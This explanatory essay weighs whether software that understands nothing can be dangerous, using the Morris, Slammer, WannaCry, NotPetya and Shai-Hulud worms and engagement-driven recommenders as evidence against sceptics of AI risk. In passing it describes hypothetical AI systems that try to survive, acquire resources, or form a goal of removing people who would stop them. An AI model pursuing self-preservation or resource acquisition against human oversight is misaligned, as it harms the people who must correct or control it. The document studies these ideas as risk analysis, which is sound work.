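# Large harm from software that understands nothing: worms, recommenders and trading programs as evidence about AI risk

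## What claim are these cases meant to refute?

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a machine cannot be a serious danger of its own unless it understands the world it acts on. They also hold that software understands nothing, and some of them think it never will. Their critics point to damage that ordinary software has already done. In May 2017 WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a user's help), locked the files on hundreds of thousands of machines and forced English hospitals to turn patients away. Recommenders, the programs that choose and order what a person sees on a social-media site, learned to win clicks by manipulating people's preferences, with disastrous consequences for democracy, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. In 2012 defective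 code in the trading programs of Knight Capital, an American brokerage, made millions of trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million before tax. Rob Bensinger uses this case in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of AI.

None of these programs plausibly understood what it was damaging, so any one of them might be enough to refute the general claim. Whether one does depends on the exact claim, and people make different versions of it.

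### Grounding, understanding and optimization

Grounding is the connection between a system's internal symbols or states and the things in the world they are about. Someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese lacks this connection. Each entry leads only to more characters, never to a horse or a glass of water. People who think computers are in the same position usually add that they would need perception, action or a body to connect their symbols to the world.

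Understanding here means having states that represent what one is affecting and using them to choose what to do. An extortionist who picks a hospital because hospitals pay quickly has understanding in this sense, while a worm that reaches a hospital by trying network addresses at random does not. The definition leaves out consciousness, which is a separate question, though some of the sceptics tie the two together.

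Optimization is search, learning or selection that pushes a measurable quantity up or down. A recommender optimizes when it keeps adjusting its choices so that people watch for longer. Viewing time is its proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers or users care about. A program that follows a fixed rule is not optimizing, however much it does. Optimization requires only a quantity and a way of changing it, so a system can optimize without representing anything about the people whose behavior the quantity measures.

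### The argument in premises

With those terms in hand, the sceptical position comes down to three lines.

1. A machine can be a danger of its own only if it has a grounded understanding of the world.
2. Disembodied machines have no grounded understanding.
3. Therefore disembodied machines are no danger of their own.

Critics use these cases against the argument's first premise, the grounding requirement that a machine must understand something to be dangerous. Most of the dispute about AI and meaning concerns the other premise, that software understands nothing, and after decades the parties still disagree about what would count as evidence. The cases let a critic avoid that dispute by granting that software understands nothing and pointing to software that was dangerous anyway. One such case is enough, because the requirement covers all machines, and the case need not resemble advanced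 AI (general-purpose systems that can plan and act over many steps) in any other respect. That resemblance is needed only if someone goes on to infer by analogy from worms how future AI will behave.

The difficulty is that "danger" and "of its own" are ambiguous. Somebody wrote the worm and a firm switched on the trading program, so a defender of the claim can say that the danger came from those people. "Danger" can also mean anything from a morning's financial losses to human extinction. Software that wrecks a hospital's computers is good evidence against the claim that machines that understand nothing do no great harm, but no evidence against the claim that they cannot conquer the world. So it matters both what each sceptic says the machine lacks and which danger they think this rules out.

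### What the sceptics say is missing

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, wrote the best-known version of the claim in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, in a review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the risk that machines far cleverer than people will destroy them. Searle relied on his 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives Chinese characters, and uses a rulebook to choose which characters to pass back. To readers outside, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that running a program can never by itself amount to understanding. In the 1980 paper, which the MIT Open Learning Library reproduces, he attacks only "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He had no objection there to "weak AI", which treats the computer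 as a tool for studying the mind. The thought experiment therefore sets no limit on what a computer can do.

To get from there to a conclusion about safety, the 2014 essay needs a further premise, which is that a machine without consciousness has no real motives. Searle says that appropriate behaviour is enough for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess, whether or not the computer is conscious. But a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" would need real malice, which he thinks is impossible without consciousness. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his line that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle also allows that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognise. He denies only that computers might set out to do it from beliefs and desires of their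 own. A worm with a human author therefore seems at first sight like a case he has already allowed for.

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that it is a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. He says that AI lacks, in his words, volition and intentionality. In his view, deep learning gives a machine no intent or overarching goals, and it doesn't help the machine explain how it knows something or work out what would follow if that thing were false. A malevolent AI would need all of these, as well as an understanding of human motives. Brooks adds that it would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could out-manipulate people, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He also says that researchers have known for decades about the symbol grounding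 problem, the difficulty of tying a machine's symbols to things, and have made little progress on it.

Brooks's example is the Roomba. It finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, stops short of stairs, and circles a dirty spot until the noise of dirt in its air flow drops below a threshold. It has no category for humans and does not know that houses exist. Brooks uses it to show how far such a machine is from being able to bear people ill will, and he is right about that. But if a machine can do useful work in a house without knowing that houses exist, it is not obvious why harmful work should require more understanding, and Brooks gives no separate reason to think so. He could fairly answer that he was writing about evil intentions and not about accidents, which would save his claim but make it much narrower than his title.

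Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than Brooks. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence) is impossible, not just centuries away. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), keeps the core argument of the 2022 first edition, which a reader's review sets out step by step (Astral Codex Ten, *Your Book Review*, 2023). To build AGI, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence, which is complex in the technical sense in which weather and economies are complex. Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough for a computer to emulate them, so better hardware or more data will not make AGI possible.

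In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) state the formal part of their argument in terms of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic when following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all the cases at once. In an example they borrow from economics, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged across many players, wealth grows each round by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. A single player who keeps playing gets the geometric mean, √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, and so loses about 5% a round. Human behaviour, they argue, is non-ergodic in a much worse way, because it has no recurrent pattern to sample. This matters for machine learning because it selects a model for its small error on past data, and that error is evidence about the future only if the new data come from the same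 distribution. They say this condition always fails in an open human environment.

The argument that AI is safe depends on the claim that machines cannot have a will. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because mathematics cannot model either. They conclude that AI will never become uncontrollable, because every AI application rests on human intentions, even when the intention is to produce random outputs, according to the University at Buffalo's press release for the first edition, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022).

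That "therefore" needs its own argument, because a program can depend entirely on someone's intentions when it starts and be beyond anyone's control an hour later. The mathematics does not support the inference either, and may weaken it. If a good record in training guarantees nothing once conditions change, people have a reason to be nervous about putting any such system in charge of something important. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests, half playfully, that complexity may show that AI can never come with formal guarantees of safety, rather than that AI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith complain in 2026 that code written by language models, which cannot take in the surrounding architecture, too often leads to outages after deployment. So they accept that software does damage because it lacks understanding, but reject the idea that it could ever intend harm.

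*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023; journal version 2024) argues from biology. Jaeger identifies three differences between living things and algorithms, and his argument rests mainly on the one about goals. An organism manufactures itself. A cell makes its own proteins and fats, folds and assembles them, and maintains the internal conditions these processes need. Staying alive is thus a goal that the organism has without anyone supplying it. An algorithm gets its goals, data and computational environment from outside, so it "always acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all".

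The body matters here because organisms do not separate the symbolic from the physical, whereas engineers design computers to keep software and hardware as far apart as possible. Putting the software into a robot does not remove that separation, Jaeger says, so adding wheels and cameras will not produce an agent. The last difference is that organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading and most problems are ill-defined, while an algorithm's world is small, consisting only of its instructions and formatted data, with everything already defined.

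Jaeger's requirement does not include understanding. He says that natural agency requires neither cognition nor intention, and his example of an agent is a bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient. Bacteria have killed a great many people. They are not machines, so they do not contradict the grounding requirement as stated, but anyone who accepts Jaeger's biology already believes that something can be very dangerous on its own account without understanding anything. Jaeger also grants that algorithms can have purposes and a degree of autonomy, and that they can implement models of the physical world. He accepts that software can be dangerous, and concludes that people should talk about the dangers of present-day narrow AI and stop talking about artificial agents.

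In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an article from Georgia Tech in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Mueller (2025) criticises the idea of AGI itself, which the subtitle calls an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. A sceptic could also argue that a machine is no threat by itself unless it has physical effectors (parts that act on matter, such as arms or motors), its own energy supply and the capacity to replicate. Worms have replicated since the 1980s, but only as software. A worm copies its code without building computers or generating electricity, and it runs on equipment that people keep plugged in. This could support the sceptic, since the owners could in principle unplug the equipment, but it could also count against the sceptic, because a program that spreads through a hospital doesn't need its own effectors when the hospital's scanners and pumps are already attached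 to the network.

A looser version of the argument appears in online discussion of AI risk. It holds that a chatbot trained on text knows words only by their links to other words, and that any goals it has are about conversation. On this view, until someone trains an AI in the physical world or a realistic virtual one, and gives it goals about that world, general intelligence is not close and the risk of an existential catastrophe is too low to measure. This argument depends on how engineers currently train their systems, and would no longer apply if they changed their methods. Today's AI agents, which operate live software on people's behalf, already partly reflect such a change.

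The plain grounding requirement therefore appears only in Brooks and in that forum argument. The other sceptics would substitute a different requirement, and a case that refutes one version may not refute another.

### Replies that do without the cases

Several people answered Searle and Brooks without mentioning worms or recommenders. Hibbard argued in one page that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not the machine is conscious. He wrote that computers that can drive cars are already a hazard, and that computers running the whole world economy would be a great one. He is right about the hazard, and Searle could agree with most of the argument, since Searle also says that behaviour is enough for driving. But the argument does not address Searle's claim that a machine would never set out to do harm from desires of its own.

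In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues against that claim. He accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument. But Searle has also conceded that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. If Searle is right, such a duplicate would have no real beliefs or desires. It would still need computational structures that do the same job, or its behaviour would not match the person's. Häggström calls these structures z-beliefs and z-desires, with z for zombie. A human being can form new desires, including the desire to wipe out humanity, so Searle must either accept that the duplicate could form the corresponding z-desire or take back his concession.

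Häggström also gives the example of a chess program, for readers who find duplicated brains far-fetched. To compare lines of play, the program assigns a value to the position at the end of each one, using a formula with many adjustable parameters. It plays many fast games against versions of itself and keeps the parameter settings that win. Suppose the tuning gives a high value to certain pawn structures combined with two rooks on the c-file. The program will then strongly tend to put its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. It has formed a z-desire, which is as effective against an opponent as a real desire would be. Häggström asks why, if a chess program can do that unsupervised, a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips could not form a z-desire to get rid of the people in its way.

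Häggström's reply is hard for Searle to escape because it rests on a point Searle himself concedes. It has less force against the others, who concede less. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could obtain the model that the duplicate brain requires, which would mean specifying the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy. Jaeger could point out that a chessboard is a clear example of a small world, and that the program's ultimate aim, to win, came from its programmers. The paperclip machine raises a further problem, because in Häggström's telling it works out that people will try to stop it. It therefore has a great deal of z-understanding, which counts as understanding under the definition above. Häggström has shown that a dangerous machine need not be conscious, but he has not settled whether it needs to represent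 the world it endangers.

Bensinger wrote in January 2015 that Brooks and Searle were arguing against a film plot in which computers grow more human until they resent their masters. Bostrom is worried about systems that can plan, which means generating sequences of actions and promoting those that rank higher in some ordering, and that can build and test predictive models. A system that is very good at both could treat people as resources or competition just by carrying out the actions its planning favours. Invasive species drive their competitors to extinction in much the same way, without hating them.

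He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Quality here means the expected utility of the outcome, and a human designer presumably specifies the utility function. Russell sees two problems. The function may not match what people value, which is very hard to pin down. Also, any sufficiently capable system will try to survive and acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has.

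Russell also describes how a mismatch turns into harm. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, suppose a system maximizes *x*, where *x* + *y* ≤ 1 and neither variable can be negative. The optimum is *x* = 1, which forces *y* to 0. If people care about *y* but nobody wrote it into the objective, they lose all of it. If *x* and *y* don't compete, *y* may be unharmed, so Russell's "often" is a necessary qualifier.

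This shows that a machine doesn't need malice to be dangerous, but not that it can do without grounding. A system that makes high-quality decisions about the physical world needs an accurate model of it, and a direct understanding of the world is one of the things Brooks says machines lack. Relatedly, Bensinger acknowledges that he cannot rule out that a machine would need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do. His Knight Capital example does show that code can do great damage when it does something its programmers did not intend, but it gives less support to Russell's argument than it seems to. Russell is worried about machines that decide well in pursuit of the wrong goal, whereas Knight's software made ruinous decisions by anybody's standard, including the firm's.

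By then, the psychologist Gary Marcus had already given the answer from cases in the *Wall Street Journal* of December 2014, in a form that did not depend on the software being intelligent. In an excerpt carried without a byline by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, he argued that even a mediocre program can cause serious harm once people give it enough power. Marcus (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, thought that superintelligent machines were unlikely to arrive soon and that the nearer danger was handing control to automated systems that might not be up to the job. His examples were stock markets and driverless cars, and he proposed research on program verification and laws for risky uses.

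Marcus was sceptical of machines' abilities. He wrote that computers of the day could land aeroplanes but lacked a teenager's ability to pick up a new video game. *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (Electronic Design, 2014) countered that DeepMind's software had already mastered several old Atari games. Marcus's point about damage holds whoever was right about that. The excerpt describes flash crashes in which minor bugs lost hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes, which fits Knight Capital's loss better than a market-wide crash. He argues that the danger depends on the power a program has. Brokers and media companies gave their programs power on purpose, while WannaCry gained it through a Windows flaw that many owners had not yet patched.

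## How did computer worms do so much damage?

A worm starts with very little power, running on one machine, and gains more by copying itself to other machines. The large outbreaks did harm because the worms spread faster than people could stop them, and because some of the infected machines did work that people depended on. A program can spread that fast and reach those machines without containing any information about the work they do.

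### How a random-scanning worm grows

The simplest design is the random-scanning worm, which repeats one short loop. It picks a network address at random, sends a copy of itself there, and starts again. Most copies reach an address with no computer behind it, or a computer running different software, and nothing happens. Occasionally a copy reaches a machine with the flaw the worm exploits. That machine runs the copy, so two machines are now repeating the loop.

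The loop needs only a source of random numbers, which it uses as addresses, and something to send. It doesn't need a map of the network, a list of valuable targets or a record of the addresses it has already tried, and it treats a bank's server the same way as a student's desktop. Some worms do select targets, as Stuxnet did when it searched for the controllers of Iranian centrifuges, but a worm can spread without doing so.

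Slammer, also known as Sapphire, was about as simple as a worm can be. It spread in January 2003 between computers running a Microsoft database product. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, puts its length at 376 bytes, or about five lines of printed text. Slammer fitted into a single message that needed no reply, whereas Code Red, a worm of 2001, opened a connection to each address and waited for a reply before going further. A running copy of Slammer therefore never received any sign of whether its last message had infected a machine. Nothing in the program represented the machines it was affecting, so it had no understanding in the sense defined earlier.

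Its early growth followed the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations in a limited space. Write *I* for the number of infected hosts (computers on the network), *N* for the number of vulnerable hosts and *r* for the early growth rate. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *rI*(1 − *I*/*N*)

While *I* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and each infected host adds *r* new ones per second, so infections grow exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / *r* seconds. As *I* approaches *N*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops, because most copies of the worm reach hosts that are already infected.

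The rate *r* depends on two things. Internet addresses in 2003 were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion. If every infected host sends *s* copies a second to addresses drawn evenly from that range, each copy has a chance of *N*/2³² of reaching a vulnerable host, and

*r* = *sN*/2³²

A worm's author can therefore raise *r* just by making the program send faster. Knowing where the vulnerable machines are would also help, but speed can make up for not knowing.

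### Slammer's speed, calculated and measured

During the first minute, Moore and colleagues found, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. That gives *r* = ln 2 / 8.5 ≈ 0.082 per second. (They also quote an initial rate of 7 per minute, which appears to be the number of doublings, since 60/8.5 is about 7. On the same scale *r* is about 4.9 per minute.) In the first half hour they recorded 74,856 infected addresses. Taking *N* as 75,000 and solving for the scanning speed,

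*s* = *r* × 2³² / *N* ≈ 0.082 × 4.29 × 10⁹ / 75,000 ≈ 4,700 scans per second

The researchers measured an average of about 4,000 scans per second for each infected host in the early phase, and the fastest single machine they saw managed 26,000. The calculated and measured averages agree about as well as the data allow. The margin of error on the doubling time alone allows an *s* from 4,200 to 5,300. *N* is uncertain too, because 75,000 is a minimum. Mistakes in Slammer's random-number routine confined each copy to part of the address range, so some infected machines never scanned the addresses the researchers were watching. If there were 88,000 vulnerable hosts, the equation would give the measured 4,000.

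Code Red took about 37 minutes to double its infections, some 260 times as long as Slammer. It still infected more machines, over 359,000, because more machines had the flaw it used. Speed also puts smaller groups of machines at risk. Before Slammer, a flaw that affected only 20,000 computers seemed a poor target for a worm that scanned at random, because it would rarely hit one of them. But according to the equation, a worm making 4,000 scans per second would reach 90% of them in about eleven minutes, provided the network could carry the traffic.

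That proviso mattered for Slammer itself. The equation predicts that a worm starting from one host will infect 90% of the vulnerable machines in a time of ln(9(*N* − 1))/*r*, which for Slammer is about two and three-quarter minutes. Slammer took roughly ten minutes. Its growth matched the curve closely at first but then abruptly levelled off, because later copies could not send as fast as the equation assumes. After about three minutes, Slammer's total output peaked at a little over 55 million scans a second. If 75,000 hosts had each kept up the early rate of 4,000 scans a second, the total would have been 300 million. The network could carry less than a fifth of that, so new copies had to share the same lines with old ones.

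The congestion that slowed the worm also did the damage. Slammer carried no payload, so it had no instructions to delete, lock or steal anything. But a single infected machine could usually send more traffic than its site's whole internet connection could carry, which cut off every other computer there. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes the large majority of the disruption to infected machines flooding their own sites' connections in this way. Some network equipment also crashed, probably because so many messages to so many different addresses used up its memory or processing power.

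### What Slammer disrupted

Emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, lost the terminals they used to enter data from 911 calls, and part of Bank of America's cash-machine network failed. Airlines cancelled flights, and the outages interfered with elections. Moore and colleagues cite newspaper reports for the emergency and cash-machine failures and don't estimate their cost, so these failures are better evidence of how widely the worm's effects spread than of how serious they were.

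The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2003), described the worm's effects on the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in a notice to other operators. On 25 January the worm's traffic overloaded the site's network until its computers could not communicate with each other. By 4.50 pm staff had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows the reactor's most important readings in one place, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer had failed by 5.13 pm and was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

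The company's firewall blocked the kind of message Slammer used, but the worm came in from a consultant's firm, over a line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the engineers in charge of the plant's computers did not know about it.

The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the plant's control and protection functions kept working, although the losses burdened the operators. The reactor was already shut down, according to the NRC's (2003) press release about the notice. Still, the case shows that a program picking addresses at random can disable monitoring equipment at a nuclear plant without anyone aiming it there.

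The staff at Davis-Besse removed Slammer by shutting down the infected server, since the worm existed only in the machine's memory. They then installed the patch and reconnected the server. Elsewhere, many sites began filtering out Slammer's messages within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. The filtering was easy because the messages were distinctive and used a channel that little essential traffic needs. If the worm had used the channel that carries web pages, filtering might have done more harm than the worm.

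People could not have reacted fast enough. In the minute an administrator might take to read an alarm, the number of infected machines would double seven times, growing more than a hundredfold. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms would have to be automatic. They also pointed out that a worm that stopped sending after ten minutes could have stayed hidden on tens of thousands of machines, and that investigators might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

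### The overload that Morris did not intend

Fourteen years before Slammer, Robert Tappan Morris made a damaging mistake about how fast a worm would multiply. Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released his worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his criminal conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and designed the program to spread widely but use too little computing time to interfere with anyone's work.

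This worm used more information than Slammer did. It collected the names of other machines from each computer it entered, and it tried likely passwords on the accounts it found there. None of this information was about the research people were using the computers for.

Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris had the program check for a running copy before installing another. But he worried that administrators would protect clean machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the program install itself anyway one time in seven. He expected surplus copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, which they typically did every week or two.

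He badly underestimated how often the check would happen. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that the University of Pennsylvania's machines were not vulnerable but logged 210 attempts in twelve hours. If a single vulnerable machine had faced that many, the one-in-seven rule would have left it with about thirty extra copies in half a day, long before the next routine shutdown. Those copies would also have attacked other machines, creating more copies and worsening the overload.

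The check also had timing errors. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989), whose team at MIT took the program apart, put more weight on these errors than on the rule. If several copies arrived within a few seconds, or the machine was already slow, the check could fail and all the copies would carry on. An overloaded machine was therefore likely to become more overloaded. Even a copy that was due to stop spent some time guessing passwords first.

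Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, describes the one-in-seven rule slightly differently from the court. In his account, a random choice made one copy in seven skip the check permanently. He thinks this was probably the main cause of the overload. On a gateway computer at the University of Utah, the load average, which indicates how many programs are waiting for their turn to run, climbed to 100 within about an hour of infection. It would normally have been below 10 at that time of night. Princeton's main computer crashed when its load average reached 68.

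The trial record supports the conclusion that Morris released the worm deliberately but did not intend the overload. He had written a check against reinfection, which somebody who wanted to bring machines down would have had little reason to include. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Spafford warned people not to assume that they knew the motive. He thought an accidental release was unlikely and that the worm's author had possibly meant to clog the network.

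The court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he had meant to gain access without permission, not that he had meant to cause a loss.

Nobody made an official count of the infected machines, and the often-repeated figure of about 6,000 is far from certain. It comes from reports at the time. The congressional auditor, the GAO (1989), traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's computers, which journalists then applied to the roughly 60,000 computers on the whole internet. Eichin and Rochlis, who were there when their colleagues spoke to journalists, call the 10% "a pure guess". A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network thought that between 1,000 and 3,000 was more accurate.

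The same researcher put the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure must be too low, because two government laboratories reported larger combined losses to the GAO, mostly in staff time: $72,500 at NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 at Lawrence Livermore. The worm did not destroy or alter anyone's files, although experts told the GAO that a few changes to the program would have made it do so.

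Volunteers ended the outbreak. Programmers at several universities captured and studied copies of the worm, and Berkeley published a first set of fixes before six in the morning on 3 November. Most sites were clean within two days. Many had disconnected from the network or shut off their email, which protected some of them but also kept out the instructions for removing the worm. Monitors kept recording infection attempts until early December.

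### WannaCry in English hospitals

The harm that WannaCry did to the public in May 2017 is much more fully recorded. WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware, software that locks a machine's files so that attackers can demand payment for releasing them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, examined its effect on England's National Health Service in its *Investigation* (2017). The health service was not a specific target.

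The worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46, more than half, reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, because central advice came too late. Others lost access to records or test results that they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected machines at 595 general practices.

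Staff went back to pen and paper. Hospitals had trouble sending scans between departments and testing blood and tissue samples, because the equipment was locked or technicians had disconnected it for safety. NHS England found 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, only 1% of the total, but that count excludes the equipment staff had disconnected. Five trusts had to send emergency patients to other hospitals, and at least 139 people lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer.

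NHS England identified 6,912 appointments cancelled because of WannaCry, not counting repeat outpatient appointments. It then used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494, the figure of about 19,000 that accounts of the attack often mention. The true number could be quite different, and NHS England did not plan to find it. No one counted the cancelled appointments with general practitioners or the diverted ambulances. The National Audit Office found that the health service had not calculated what the attack cost, though officials said that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom.

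No NHS organisation reported any harm to a patient, which is some reassurance, but those reports depended on trusts noticing harm and passing it on. A person whose condition worsened because of a delayed appointment might never appear in them. The evidence therefore supports the claim that WannaCry greatly disrupted medical care, but it doesn't establish that the worm injured or killed anyone in England.

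WannaCry stopped locking machines on the evening of the first day, when a security researcher activated an internet domain that the program tried to contact. The program did not lock a machine if the domain responded, so the domain worked as a kill switch. Over the following months the authorities found another 92 organisations whose systems had tried to contact it. Some of these attempts probably came from security staff investigating the worm, while others may have come from infected machines that the kill switch had kept from locking. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in two regions that the worm reached early in the day. If the researcher had acted a day later, the damage would probably have been much greater.

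Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, two months before the attack, and NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent trusts two alerts asking them to install it. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. It is reasonable to blame the harm on bad maintenance, but many large organisations are slow to install patches, so a program that only needs to find unpatched machines is dangerous.

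### NotPetya and the $10 billion estimate

NotPetya, which began spreading on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, did more financial damage than any of the worms described so far. It entered companies through a hijacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread by itself across their internal networks and scrambled the contents of their disks. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have brought the data back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Ukraine was the main target, but the worm also spread through multinational firms whose Ukrainian offices were connected to the rest of their networks.

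The usual estimate of the total cost, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed the figure to the journalist Andy Greenberg, who reported it in *Wired* in 2018. The government did not publish its method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The losses that individual companies reported are firmer evidence. Greenberg listed $870 million at the drugmaker Merck, about $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the building-materials firm Saint-Gobain and about $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

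Those four losses add up to about $2 billion, a fifth of the White House total. The rest would have to come from many smaller victims, Ukrainian public bodies and customers whose goods did not arrive. Their losses could make up the difference, depending on how far down the supply chain one counts. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. A total of several billion dollars therefore seems safe, but the $10 billion figure is an official's rough estimate.

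NotPetya had no worldwide kill switch. Inside many firms it stopped only when it ran out of machines to reach or when staff pulled out the cables, and the firms then had to rebuild their networks. Maersk's chairman said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. According to Greenberg, Maersk could restore the directory that controlled access to its network only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline before the worm reached it.

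### Shai-Hulud in the npm registry

A more recent worm, Shai-Hulud, spread through the code that programmers share. It appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public registry of ready-made JavaScript packages. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys and posted what it found in a public repository. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it used the key to release infected versions of that programmer's own packages. Anyone who installed those versions could pass the worm on.

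The logistic equation describes this kind of spread less well than Slammer's, because the chance of infection depends on who uses whose code. A package that thousands of projects download automatically can spread the worm much further than one that nobody uses. The worm did not need to identify important packages, because each stolen key gave it access to the packages that the key's owner could publish.

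The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages in the first outbreak. That count is a poor measure of damage, because the number of times each package was downloaded while infected may have ranged from zero to a great many. GitHub, which runs npm, removed the packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. A second version appeared in November 2025, and the security firm Wiz found more than 25,000 affected repositories across about 350 users. This version could also delete a user's files if it found no keys it could use.

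GitHub is npm's sole operator, so it could clean up the registry, whereas nobody could have cleaned up the whole internet after Slammer. In December it also cancelled an older type of long-lived publishing key. But these measures could not recover the secrets the worm had already made public. Late that month, thieves took about $8.5 million from users of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, and the company linked the theft to keys exposed in the November outbreak.

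## What harm have engagement-driven recommenders done?

Harm from a recommender is much harder to measure than harm from WannaCry, which left locked computers that auditors could count. A recommender only orders posts and videos, and users decide what to open. Any damage builds up over months or years in people who have many other reasons to be angry or unhappy. It is easy to explain how ranking for attention could hurt people, and researchers have good evidence that it changes what people see. They have weaker evidence that it has made people unhappier or more hostile to one another.

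### How a recommender fills a feed

When someone opens a feed, the recommender first gathers candidates, perhaps a thousand posts out of many millions. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others are posts that people with similar histories liked. A model then uses records of past behaviour to estimate how the person will react to each candidate: the chance of a click, a like or a reply, and the likely viewing time. The program combines these estimates into a score,

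score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where each *p* is a predicted reaction and each *w* is a weight that the company's engineers have chosen. The program sorts the candidates by score, shows the highest first and records what the person does. Those records become training data, so the next version of the model predicts more reactions to the kinds of post that drew them last time.

A recommender is a less clear example of software without understanding than Slammer, which held no information about the machines it reached. Recommenders hold a lot of information about their users, usually as lists of numbers that summarise what each person has clicked and watched, but they use those numbers only to predict reactions. If someone watches a video to the end and feels miserable afterwards, the system records a completed view and counts it as a success.

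Suppose a feed has ten slots and two kinds of item to fill them. Each A item holds a viewer for 3 minutes, and on reflection the viewer values it at +1. Each B item holds the viewer for 5 minutes, but on reflection the viewer values it at −1. A recommender that ranks by viewing time fills every slot with B items, so the viewer spends 50 minutes on the feed for a total value of −10. Ten A items would have taken 30 minutes and given a total value of +10.

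The recommender needs only two averages to get this result. After showing each kind of item a few times, it has recorded about 3 minutes for A and 5 for B, so it ranks B above A. It doesn't use the viewer's own valuation of either kind.

A company could include users' opinions in the score by asking them to rate what they saw. If the score were minutes plus *λ* times the rating, A would score 3 + *λ* and B would score 5 − *λ*, so A would win whenever *λ* is greater than 1. The company would then have to collect ratings, which few users bother to give, and accept 20 fewer minutes of viewing per feed.

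The example assumes that people spend longer on things they regret. If the viewer spent longer on A than on B, ranking by time would serve the viewer well. The example also assumes that the viewer has time for all ten items. A viewer with only half an hour would get through six items like B and end at −6, and the company would get no more viewing time than from a feed of A. Experiments are therefore needed to test how closely real feeds resemble the example.

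### When the measure leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, the state of the world consists of attributes, and people are better off when any of them rises. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. A designer gives an optimizer a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the optimizer maximizes that proxy.

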